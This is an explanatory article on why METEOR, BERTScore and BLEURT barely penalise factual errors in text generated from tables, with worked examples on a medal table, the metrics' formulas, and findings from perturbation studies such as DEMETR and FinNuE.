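# Why METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT miss factual errors in text generated from tables

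## Tables, reference descriptions and what counts as a correct statement

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of prose from structured data, such as a match report from a box score, a forecast from weather readings, or a sentence about a person from a Wikipedia infobox. Researchers often score the results with METEOR, BERTScore or BLEURT, which measure how closely a text resembles a human-written description. None of them uses the data, so a description can get facts wrong with little or no effect on its score. In an example from *SciGen* (Moosavi, Rücklé and colleagues, 2021), a description that reversed the findings of a results table scored 0.87 on BERTScore, while an accurate one scored 0.86.

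The source table is the structured data that a system has to describe. The reference is a description of that table that a person wrote or selected, and it serves as the model answer. The candidate is the system's description, which is the text to be scored.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, illustrate the task with a small table from a tournament, with these medal counts:

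| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

"Canada has 3 gold medals" restates a table cell, but to write "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", a system has to find two numbers, subtract one from the other and choose "more" over "fewer". A system that writes from left to right also has to choose the "1" before it has written "more", "gold" or "Mexico", the words that determine the number. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes such systems make to this mismatch between word order and logical order.

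The table entails both sentences, meaning that if the table is right, they must be true. The first is easier to check because it only takes a lookup. A lookup can't confirm "Colombia has 4 medals in total", which is true (1 + 3 + 0), because no cell contains a 4. Chen and colleagues point out that older checkers, which extract simple facts from a sentence and match them against cells, would reject that sentence as false and would extract nothing from the comparison between Canada and Mexico.

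The references in these four datasets come from different sources. SciGen contains mostly numerical tables from computer science papers, and its references are passages, averaging 116 words, that an author of each paper marked as describing the table. LogicNLG, built by Chen and colleagues, pairs Wikipedia tables with sentences averaging 11 words, which crowd workers wrote for TabFact, an earlier set of statements labelled as supported or refuted by a table. For *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) had annotators highlight a few cells of a Wikipedia table and edit an existing Wikipedia sentence until the table supported it. The resulting references average 17.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks). *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced WikiBio, the oldest of the four, which pairs the infobox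 of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. These sentences average 26.1 tokens and were not edited to match the infobox.

When ToTTo's annotators deleted whatever the highlighted cells did not support, they changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. WikiBio's references still contain details that the infoboxes do not support, and some that contradict them. The reference for the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes gives his birth date as 21 March 1914, while the infobox gives the month as November, so a system that copies the infobox correctly will not match the reference.

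### Faithfulness, correctness and coverage

A description is faithful if it states only what the table supports, so a single unsupported piece of information makes it unfaithful. Parikh and colleagues gave their raters a looser version of this rule, in which either the table or one of the references could support the information. Correctness is the share of a description's statements that are true. Coverage is the share of the important content that the description includes.

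A description of the medal table can do well on one of faithfulness, correctness and coverage but badly on another. A candidate that consists only of "Canada has 3 gold medals" is faithful and 100% correct, but it covers one of nine medal counts. Another candidate lists all nine counts correctly and adds that Mexico won the most medals overall, when Canada and Mexico tie at six. It covers everything and nine of its ten statements are true, but the false one makes it unfaithful. A candidate that reads "Mexico won more gold medals than Canada" is false even though it mentions nothing from outside the table.

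That last kind of error is common in practice. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked four open language models to write statements such as "most people over 70 are retired" about small statistical tables, and checked each statement by running a short program against the table. They scored separately whether a statement kept to things in the table and whether it was true. All the statements from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, kept to things in the table, but only 48.7% were true. For the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, over 90% were true.

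Coverage is hard to measure because somebody has to decide what is important. One could count all nine medal cells, but a sports reporter might care only about who came first. Parikh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the highlighted cells, and asked raters what percentage of them each candidate mentioned. One of their best systems covered 89.0% of the highlighted cells, but raters judged only 76.2% of its sentences faithful.

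A text can also make mostly supported claims but omit many relevant facts. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) had language models explain decisions in Formula 1 races, where fixed rules applied to the timing data yield a full list of the facts that a good explanation should contain. In Portuguese, the model with the highest share of supported claims (grok-4.3, at 89%) stated only 46% of the relevant facts, and it ranked last of six when Santillana combined the two figures. When a prompt asked the models to state every supportable fact, average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

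So checking only whether statements are true rewards a system for writing less. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) included a separate coverage test to rule out that a system looked faithful merely because its output was short.

### Four labels for a statement

To measure these properties by hand, Moosavi and colleagues took 58 tables from SciGen, broke every reference and every generated description into individual statements, and gave each generated statement one of four labels. The labels depend on the reference as well as the table. Suppose the reference for the medal table is "Canada obtained the most gold medals, 1 more than Mexico", which makes two statements. Then one sentence for each label could be:

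| Label | Meaning | Medal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | The reference makes an equivalent statement | Canada won more gold medals than any other nation. |
| Extra | The reference does not, but the table shows it to be true | Colombia has 4 medals in total. |
| Incorrect | It concerns the table and is false | Mexico obtained 1 more gold medal than Canada. |
| Hallucinated | It has nothing to do with the table | Heavy rain delayed the opening ceremony. |

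In SciGen's labels, "entailed" means that the statement follows from the reference, whereas in most other work on tables, including LogicNLG, it means that the statement follows from the table.

Moosavi and colleagues turn the labels into four ratios for each description:

- Recall is the number of entailed statements divided by the number of statements in the reference.
- Precision is the number of entailed statements divided by the number of generated statements.
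- Correctness is the number of entailed and extra statements together, divided by the number of generated statements.
- Hallucination is the number of hallucinated statements divided by the number of generated statements.

A candidate made up of the four medal sentences above would have a recall of 1/2, a precision of 1/4, a correctness of 2/4 and a hallucination rate of 1/4. Precision is lower than correctness only because of the sentence about Colombia, which is true but covers something the reference's writer chose not to mention.

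Two cautions apply. Correctness in this form counts every entailed statement as true, so it assumes that the reference itself is right about the table. That is reasonable for SciGen, where the scientists who produced the tables also wrote the passages, and much less so for WikiBio. The labels also leave no obvious place for a sentence like "Mexico won its first gold medal on the opening day", which is about the table's subject but which the table can neither confirm nor refute. Santillana has a category for it, "unverifiable", next to "supported" and "contradicted". (He also uses "precision" for the supported share of all claims, which is what Moosavi and colleagues call correctness.)

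### Comparing with the reference or with the table

METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT are reference-based metrics, which compute a score from the candidate and the reference. Source-based metrics instead check the candidate against the table. METEOR matches words, while BERTScore compares embeddings (lists of numbers by which a language model represents each word in its context). BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings.

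Researchers often call all three metrics surface-level, although the label fits METEOR best. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) use it only for METEOR and other word-matching scores, and classify BERTScore and BLEURT as "semantic or neural". For factual errors, this distinction matters less than the fact that none of the three takes the table as input.

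Scores against the references and scores against the tables can move in opposite directions. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right, on 500 ToTTo examples. They scored its sentences against the references with BLEU, an older metric that counts shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words), and against the tables with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. When the number of worked examples in the prompt went from zero to five, BLEU rose from 11.3 to 22.0, while the entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

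The entailment model can make mistakes, and Merimi and colleagues warn that a fluent sentence with one wrong name can still score well. But their own reading of thirty sentences per model gives its results some support. LLaDA with extra training on ToTTo reached the best BLEU score in the study, but they judged 27% of its sentences faithful, against 47% for the original LLaDA, a difference of six sentences.

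Priyanka and colleagues found a similar split in a larger comparison, on texts generated from small sets of linked facts rather than tables. T5-large, an older model trained for the task, scored highest on most reference-based metrics in two of three datasets. Two language models used as judges compared the texts with the source facts, and both ranked T5-large below all four of the newer, prompted models. On individual texts from one dataset, the reference-based metrics correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.92, but with the judges' faithfulness scores at only 0.06 to 0.36.

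This does not mean the judges were right. The researchers checked 110 texts from each model by hand and found faithfulness problems in 14 from T5-large and 9 from the newer model, a difference that chance could explain. The newer model's errors were all plausible additions that the source did not support, and the judges missed nearly all of them.

### How researchers test a metric

Researchers need to test a metric before relying on it, usually by checking how well its scores agree with human ratings of the same candidate texts. They can compare the scores text by text or system by system.

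The formulas in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) make the difference exact. Let m systems each describe n tables. For table i, let Xᵢ be the list of m human scores and Yᵢ the list of m metric scores, and let C be a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). Then:

- text-level agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), the average of the correlations for the individual tables;
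- system-level agreement = C(X̄, Ȳ), where X̄ and Ȳ list each system's average score over all the tables.

For C, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) lists the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall coefficients as common choices at system level. Another common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do.

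Averaging can hide a great deal. Take two invented systems, A and B, that each describe four tables:

| | A is | Metric's score for A | B is | Metric's score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | true | 0.50 | false | 0.52 |
| Table 2 | true | 0.50 | false | 0.52 |
| Table 3 | true | 0.50 | false | 0.52 |
| Table 4 | false | 0.70 | true | 0.40 |
| Overall | 3 of 4 true | 0.55 | 1 of 4 true | 0.49 |

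The metric ranks A above B, and A is the better system, so system-level agreement is perfect. But on every table the metric makes a ranking error, meaning that it scores an incorrect description above a correct one, so text-level agreement is −1.

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) tested 21 automatic metrics, including METEOR, on 2,460 generated sentences about restaurants and hotels. They concluded that the metrics were reasonable guides to the quality of whole systems but unreliable for single sentences. No metric that compares words with the reference correlated above 0.30 with human ratings of individual sentences. When the metrics were used to rank two sentences for the same input, with ties allowed, they matched human rankings 30.6% to 49.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% to 44.5% for a random score. The evidence that the metrics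 work for whole systems is thin, since each of the three datasets had only two systems to compare.

*Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) argues for evaluating metrics at the text level because this better supports error analysis. That seems right for factual mistakes. An average over thousands of sentences cannot show whether a metric scores a false sentence about Canada's medals above a true one.

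Novikova and colleagues asked their raters about informativeness, naturalness and overall quality. Informativeness, meaning whether the sentence gave all the useful information in the input, is close to coverage. None of the three questions was directly about whether the sentence was true.

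## How METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT calculate a score

METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT all come from research on machine translation, where developers needed a cheap way to measure how close a system's output was to a human translation.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several weaknesses of BLEU, then the most common score for translations. Their main complaint was that BLEU measures precision (how much of the candidate appears in the reference) but not recall (how much of the reference appears in the candidate). Both terms refer to words here, whereas in SciGen's hand labels they refer to whole statements.

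METEOR first aligns the two texts. Each word can pair with at most one word in the other text, and the pairing runs in three stages:

1. Pair identical words.
2. Among the words left over, pair those with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers".
3. Among the words still left over, pair synonyms, using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.

If a stage allows several alignments, METEOR keeps the one with the most pairs. If there is a tie, it chooses the alignment with the fewest crossings when the texts are written one above the other and lines connect the paired words. The synonym stage ignores context, so two words match if any sense of one shares an entry with any sense of the other.

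The score then follows from five short formulas:

- precision P = matched words / words in the candidate
- recall R = matched words / words in the reference
- Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)
- penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³
- score = Fmean × (1 − penalty)

Fmean is a weighted average of P and R that gives far more weight to R. A candidate that contains only half of the reference's words and nothing else (P = 1, R = 0.5) has an Fmean of 0.53. One that contains all of the reference's words and an equal number of others (P = 0.5, R = 1) has an Fmean of 0.91. Adding material, true or false, to a text that already includes the reference's words therefore lowers Fmean only a little.

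The penalty accounts for word order. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Banerjee and Lavie's example compares "the president spoke to the audience" with "the president then spoke to the audience". The six matched words form two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", and the penalty is about 0.02. The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no two matched words are adjacent in both texts.

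Banerjee and Lavie set these constants by hand after trying them on separate data. The evidence supported favouring recall. Across seven Chinese-to-English translation systems, recall alone had a correlation of 0.941 with the systems' average human scores, compared with 0.752 for precision, 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for the full METEOR formula. For individual sentences from the same systems, METEOR's correlation with human scores averaged only 0.331.

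Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe the version that Moosavi and colleagues cite for their SciGen scores. It replaces the fixed constants with adjustable ones:

- Fmean = PR / (αP + (1 − α)R)
- penalty = γ × (chunks / matched words)^β

Setting α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5 reproduces the 2005 formulas. For English, researchers chose α = 0.85, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 to maximise agreement with human judgments of translations.

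The 2014 version also matches paraphrases, which Denkowski and Lavie collect by finding phrases that translate the same foreign phrase. The four kinds of match no longer count equally. In English, an exact match counts 1, a synonym 0.8, and a shared stem or a paraphrase 0.6. Content words count three times as much as function words such as "the" and "of". An earlier version (Denkowski and Lavie, 2011) already made this distinction between content and function words.

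The new penalty lowers the score far more for small breaks in word order. When seven matched words fall into two chunks, the score drops by about 1% in the 2005 version and by 47% with the 2014 English settings. A METEOR score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

### A false sentence and a true one

The medal table from the previous section shows how the 2005 formulas treat a factual error. The reference is "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", which is true because Canada has three and Mexico has two. The first candidate below changes "more" to "fewer". This resembles the edits made by crowd workers for Chen and colleagues, who asked them to reverse a sentence's logic with as few changes as possible. The second candidate states the same fact as the reference from Mexico's side. Only identical words count as matches.

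| | "Canada obtained 1 fewer gold medal than Mexico" | "Mexico won one gold medal fewer than Canada" |
|---|---|---|
| True of the table? | No | Yes |
| Matched words | 7 of 8 (all except "fewer") | 5 of 8 (Mexico, gold, medal, than, Canada) |
| P and R | both 7/8 | both 5/8 |
| Fmean | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Chunks | 2: "Canada obtained 1", "gold medal than Mexico" | 4: "Mexico", "gold medal", "than", "Canada" |
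| Penalty | 0.5 × (2/7)³ ≈ 0.012 | 0.5 × (4/5)³ = 0.256 |
| Score | 0.875 × 0.988 ≈ 0.86 | 0.625 × 0.744 ≈ 0.47 |

The false sentence scores almost twice as high as the true one. Synonym matching would narrow the gap but not close it. If METEOR also paired "one" with "1" and "won" with "obtained", the true sentence would have seven matches out of eight, as many as the false one, but in five chunks, and it would score 0.72. It would still score lower than the false one because it names Canada and Mexico in the opposite order from the reference, and with "fewer", the sentence is true only in that order.

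The result doesn't depend on the details of the version either. In one experiment, Banerjee and Lavie describe an exact-match stage that skips a list of common function words. If "than" is on that list, the scores fall to 0.70 for the false sentence and 0.39 for the true one. The 2014 English settings, used with only exact matches and equal weight for all words, give 0.47 and 0.27.

### BERTScore

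Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. They point out that if the reference is "people like foreign cars", METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore therefore compares embeddings instead of words.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
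2. Run each text through a pretrained language model, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, to get an embedding for every token. The embedding depends on the surrounding words, so "gold" in "gold medal" and "gold" in "gold price" have different ones.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every reference token and every candidate token. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
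4. Match each token to the most similar token in the other text, and average the similarities.

For a reference with k token embeddings xᵢ and a candidate with m token embeddings yⱼ, the formulas are:

- recall R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- precision P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Take the reference "Canada won gold" and the candidate "Canada won silver", with these invented similarities:

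| Reference token | Canada | won | silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| won | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| gold | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The highest values in the three rows are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.82, so recall is 0.91. The columns have the same maxima, so precision and F1 are also 0.91. If the candidate were just "Canada won", precision would rise to 0.95, but recall would drop to 0.79 because the best match for "gold" would be "won", with a similarity of 0.47. F1 would then be 0.86, so with these numbers a candidate that names the wrong medal scores higher than one that names no medal.

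Unlike METEOR, BERTScore leaves no word unmatched. It gives every token credit for its most similar counterpart in the other text, even when the similarity is low. Several tokens can share the same counterpart. BERTScore has no penalty for word order, which affects the score only through the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also tested a more elaborate method that finds the best overall assignment between the two texts, but it gave no consistent improvement over this simple matching.

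BERTScore can also give more weight to rare tokens. The weight of a token w is its inverse document frequency, or idf:

idf(w) = −log(share of the reference texts that contain w)

In a test set with 1,000 references, a token found in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and a token found in only one has a weight of 6.9. The weighted recall multiplies each reference token's best similarity by its weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights. Zhang and colleagues saw only occasional small benefits from the weights in translation and left them out of most of their experiments. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *FinNuE* that numbers get no special treatment with or without the weights. An optional rescaling step, which spreads the scores over a wider range without changing their order, doesn't treat numbers differently either.

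Zhang and colleagues did not train BERTScore on human ratings, but they did use such ratings to choose which embeddings it compares. A language model computes embeddings in successive layers, and they chose the layer that gave the scores closest to human ratings of translations. For English, they recommend F1 with the 17th of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers. In their tests on German-to-English translations, BERTScore's F1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.550 with human judgments of individual sentences, compared with 0.415 for BLEU.

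### BLEURT

BLEURT (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) learns to predict a rating instead of applying a matching rule. BERT takes the reference and the candidate together and produces a vector v that represents the pair. A final layer then computes the predicted rating, W·v + b. Training sets W, b and BERT's own parameters, so how BLEURT rates a pair depends on its training examples.

Human ratings are expensive, and Sellam and colleagues had only a few thousand for some of their experiments. So before using any ratings, they trained the model on artificial pairs. They took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions in three ways:

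- They blanked out some words and let BERT fill the gaps, which gives a fluent sentence with different words.
- They translated the passage into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase and sometimes a realistic translation error.
- They deleted words at random, to imitate output that breaks off or leaves things out.

For each original and its altered version, the model had to predict nine signals, all of which Sellam and colleagues could compute without human labour:

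| Signals | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore (3) | The scores that these metrics give the pair (ROUGE is another word-overlap metric) |
| Back-translation likelihood (4) | How probable each text is as a round-trip translation of the other, through French and through German |
| Entailment (1) | The probabilities that the original entails the altered text, contradicts it or does neither |
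| Back-translation flag (1) | Whether the altered text came from back-translation or from filled gaps |

BLEURT's entailment signal comes closer to a factual check than any other part of the three metrics. BLEURT may learn from it that "1 fewer" contradicts "1 more", even when the sentences containing them share almost all their words. The signal also seems to help, because when Sellam and colleagues trained on one signal at a time, entailment improved agreement with human ratings, while BLEU and ROUGE reduced it.

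But this is entailment between two texts, not between a table and a text. If the reference is about gold medals, "Colombia has 4 medals in total" and "Colombia has 5 medals in total" both belong in the "neither" class, although only the first is true. The training labels also come from another model, not people, and the final rating doesn't have to follow them.

In the last stage, called fine-tuning, the model learns to predict human ratings of translations from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The training sets ranged from 5,360 rated translations for the 2017 test to 147,691 for the 2019 test. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. On the 2017 data, BLEURT had an average Kendall correlation of 0.625 with human ratings, compared with 0.580 for BERTScore with RoBERTa and 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. Without the artificial pairs, BLEURT's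 correlation was 0.598.

A learned metric may not work as well on texts unlike its training data. Sellam and colleagues tested this by training BLEURT on poor translations and evaluating it on good ones. Without training on the artificial pairs, BLEURT soon did worse than BLEU. With them it did much better, though every metric agreed less with human ratings as the test translations improved.

BLEURT was also tested on data-to-text generation, using 4,677 pairs of references and system outputs from the WebNLG challenge. People had rated the outputs for semantics, grammar and fluency. With no training on WebNLG ratings, BLEURT did about as well as BERTScore. This is some evidence that a translation metric can work on data-to-text generation, but each WebNLG input contains only one to five facts, which leaves a writer little to choose from, whereas a SciGen table has 53 cells on average.

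### The table is not an input

Zhang and colleagues define a metric as a function f(x, x̂) of a reference x and a candidate x̂. METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT all have this form, which limits the errors they can detect because the source table is not an input.

Suppose the reference is again "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" and the candidate is "Colombia has 4 medals in total". Both are true of the medal table. If one cell is changed so that Colombia has one bronze medal instead of none, the reference is still true, but the candidate is false because Colombia now has five medals. METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT each return the same score as before because neither text has changed.

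A better language model or more ratings can't fix this, because the metrics don't use the table. Even if researchers fine-tuned BLEURT on ratings of factual accuracy, it couldn't check the claim about Colombia's medals against the table.

Lacking the table matters less when a candidate contradicts the reference. If the reference is true, "Canada obtained 1 fewer gold medal than Mexico" must be false, and a good enough comparison of the two texts could show that without the table. METEOR fails on this sentence because of how it compares words.

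Leaving out the source text made sense for translation. A translator is supposed to express everything in the source sentence and add nothing, so a good reference has the same meaning as the source, in the candidate's language, and a candidate with that meaning is a good translation. Banerjee and Lavie rely on this when they argue that recall shows how far a translation covers "the entire content of the translated sentence". Sellam and colleagues also rely on it when they define the ratings BLEURT learns from as measuring how good a candidate is with respect to the reference. Leaving out the source also means that the metric doesn't have to process the source language and human raters don't have to know it.

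Comparison with a reference still works well for machine translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 automatic scoring systems on 16 language pairs. BERTScore and two other reference-based metrics filled the top three groups for scoring individual passages, ahead of large language models. Large language models did best at ranking whole translation systems. The researchers found the result for passages surprising and could not fully explain it.

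A table description doesn't have to express everything in the table. The medal table has nine counts and allows nine comparisons between two countries' counts of the same medal, which makes 18 possible statements without totals or rankings. The reference contains one of them. Chen and colleagues' dataset has five different true sentences for each table, and any of them could serve as the reference.

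SciGen's writers also had to choose what to report. Moosavi and colleagues discuss a table from a paper about whether a technique called coverage helps models to generalise. The reference says that it does. A description saying that all the systems scored higher on one test set than on another would also be true, but it would share little with the reference. The researchers chose the first point because their study was about coverage. The table's caption contains a clue to this, but a reader couldn't work it out from the numbers alone.

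When the source is a table, recall measures how much of one writer's selection the candidate repeats, rather than how much of the source it covers. Precision has a similar problem, since adding a true fact that the reference omits lowers it as much as adding a false one.

Additional references help only partly. In all three papers, a candidate's score is the highest it gets against any single reference, so a candidate that combines true statements from two references does not get full credit.

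Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on image captions, which pose the same difficulty because a picture allows many accurate descriptions. They used twelve captioning systems, with about five references per image, and compared each metric with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation with that share was 0.89 for BERTScore's recall, −0.11 for its precision and 0.32 for its F1, the version they recommend for translation. LEIC, a metric that takes the image as an input, had the highest correlation, 0.94. However, LEIC had the advantage of being trained on the same captioning data, and the test covered only twelve systems, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

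Some newer translation metrics use the source. Lavie and colleagues' baselines included COMET-22, which takes the source, the translation and the reference, and COMETKiwi, which works much like BLEURT but uses the source instead of the reference.

Even when the reference contains the relevant fact, an error may barely lower a metric's score. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations from best to worst, once by human score and once by BERTScore. One reference described poor knowledge of German as an obstacle to finding work, but the translation had "English" instead of "German". That translation ranked 558th by human score and 131st by BERTScore.

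## Why a wrong number or a reversed comparison changes the score so little

One wrong word, such as a number, a country's name or "more" in place of "fewer", can make a description of a table false even when the rest of the text matches the reference exactly. METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT all score the text as a whole, so the error changes the score little.

### One wrong word in a long description

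Suppose a candidate repeats its reference word for word, except that somewhere in the middle it has "lower" where the reference has "higher". With METEOR's 2005 formulas, the loss depends almost entirely on the length of the text. At the average reference lengths of the four datasets, the candidate scores:

| Dataset | Words in the reference | METEOR score with one wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| LogicNLG | 11 | 0.91 |
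| ToTTo | 17 | 0.94 |
| WikiBio | 26 | 0.96 |
| SciGen | 116 | 0.99 |

A SciGen candidate could therefore reverse a paper's main finding and lose 1% of its score. Under the 2014 English settings, that candidate scores about 0.73 if all words count equally. But the extra loss comes from the word-order penalty, and a harmless unmatched word in the same place lowers the score just as much.

BERTScore also averages token similarities over the text. If "lower" and "higher" have a similarity of 0.82 and every other token has a similarity of 1, a 116-token candidate scores 0.998. In practice, changing the word also shifts the neighbouring embeddings a little, so the loss would be somewhat larger. BLEURT has no averaging step, so one word could in principle halve its score.

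Giving some words more weight helps only partly. The 2014 version of METEOR gives content words three times the weight of function words. If half of the 116 words are function words, one wrong content word then accounts for 1.3% of the total weight instead of 0.9%. But a word as common as "more" may be on the list of function words, in which case it accounts for only 0.4%.

BERTScore's optional idf weights have the same weakness. They increase the penalty for a wrong name or an unusual number, and reduce it for an error in "more" or "not", which occur in many references. Even an error in a very rare token with a weight of 6.9 would lower the score of a 116-token text whose average weight is 3 by less than 0.004. Much larger weights would penalize a rare but correct synonym as much as a rare error. Word frequency is a poor guide to how much a word matters, which depends on what the sentence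 claims.

### How large the drop is

Researchers measure these losses with minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ in one small change. Here, that change makes a true statement false. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took 1,000 machine translations into English, each about 15 to 25 words long, and altered them in 35 ways. They then checked whether each metric scored the original above the altered version.

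When the change was classed as critical, such as a wrong number, a negation or a replaced name, METEOR scored the altered text lower than the original in 83% of cases, BERTScore in 98% and BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, in 99%. METEOR's failures probably include many ties, which occur when the wrong word replaces one that did not match the reference either.

So BERTScore and BLEURT nearly always register the error. The trouble is how little they take off for it. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, list BLEURT-20's average drops for DEMETR's changes, among them these:

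| Change to the candidate | Average drop in BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.15 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | 0.08 |
| One word misspelled | 0.06 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 |
| Wrong preposition or article | 0.05 |
| Final full stop removed | 0.03 |

A wrong number lowers the score about as much as a spelling mistake. BERTScore falls much further when the sentence is put in lower case. Karpinska and colleagues express each drop as a share of the drop for an empty text, and on that scale a wrong number lowers BERTScore by 0.044, while lower case lowers it by 0.33.

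These examples are translations, but *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) includes data-to-text generation among its six tasks. Sai and colleagues altered reference texts from WebNLG, for example changing a cricketer's year of birth from 1990 to 1950, and asked 15 annotators how much each kind of change affects the meaning. In translation, BERTScore and BLEURT fell far less than the annotators' ratings when numbers, names or negations changed, and Sai and colleagues describe similar results across the other tasks. They put the metric's drop and the human penalty on a scale from 0 to 1 and compare the two, so a metric whose scores span a narrow range will look insensitive even if it ranks texts well. The results therefore confirm that the drops are small, but are weaker evidence that they are too small to be useful.

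### Numbers

METEOR counts a number as either a match or not, so if the table cell contains a 3, writing 4 lowers the score as much as writing 300. That suits table descriptions quite well, since both are false. But a wrong number lowers the score no more than any other unmatched word, and writing "3.0" instead of "3" lowers it as much as writing "4".

BERTScore gives partial credit instead. Huang and colleagues found that it scores "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" at 0.97 against the same sentence with 20%. To test this systematically, they built FinNuE from 9,227 sentences in financial social media posts, news stories and the annual reports of 55 companies. They changed one number at a time and left the rest of the sentence alone, in two ways:

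- Random changes move the number up or down, in most categories by at most 100%, and give nine variants of each sentence.
- Rule-based changes follow seven patterns, such as adding a decimal (3.5 to 3.56), changing the scale (1,000 to 10,000) or converting a duration (1 week to 7 days).

A language model then filtered out sets with too many implausible variants, which left 14,651 sets of random changes and 23,730 of rule-based ones. Huang and colleagues expected BERTScore to fall as the number moved further from the original, and tested this in three ways:

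| Test | Random changes | Rule-based changes | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the closest variant above the farthest | 92% | 83% | 50% |
| Ranks all variants of a sentence by closeness (Kendall's tau) | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Given pairs from two different sentences, scores the smaller change higher | 67% | 48% | 50% |

These results are for BERTScore with BERT's embeddings. With FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further on financial documents, every result was within two percentage points of these (or 0.02 for tau), so the extra training did not help.

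The 92% result shows that BERTScore is sensitive to the size of a number, although comparing the closest variant with the farthest is the easiest test. The rule-based figures probably make BERTScore look worse than it is, because Huang and colleagues measure the distance between the bare numbers and ignore the units. By that measure, "7 days" is six away from "1 week", while "1 month" is zero away from it.

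The 48% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct order is debatable when the sentences differ. The test ranks errors by absolute distance, so it treats changing $1,000 to $1,010 as a larger error than changing $2 to $9. Most readers would consider the second error larger, but a metric that ranked them that way would fail the test.

FinNuE also measures how well BERTScore orders wrong answers, which matters little for table descriptions. If Canada has 3 gold medals, "4 gold medals" and "30 gold medals" are both false, and a useful score would separate 3 from every other number. The most relevant figure is therefore the 0.97, which means that a tenfold error in a seven-word sentence lowers the score by 0.03.

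One of Huang and colleagues' examples suggests where the trouble comes from. They compared three versions of a short sentence:

| First sentence | Second sentence | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue increased by 3.56%. | Revenue increased by 4%. | 0.9639 |
| Revenue increased by 4%. | Revenue increased by 40%. | 0.9764 |

Changing 4 to 40 is a bigger error than changing 3.56 to 4, but it gets the higher score. BERT's tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces that have their own embeddings, splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56" but keeps 4 and 40 whole. Changing 3.56 to 4 therefore leaves extra tokens with no good counterpart, while changing 4 to 40 only replaces one token with another.

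Huang and colleagues suggest that 4 matches 40 because they share a digit. That seems doubtful, since the model learns a separate embedding for each whole token. More likely, they match because they appear in the same position in otherwise identical sentences. Either way, the score depends more on how the tokeniser splits a number than on the number's value.

Newer embedding models still have this problem. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model got a question right if its embedding of the question was closer to that of the correct answer. Average accuracy was 54%, and guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for older ones, and fine-tuning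 on financial text again brought no clear gain.

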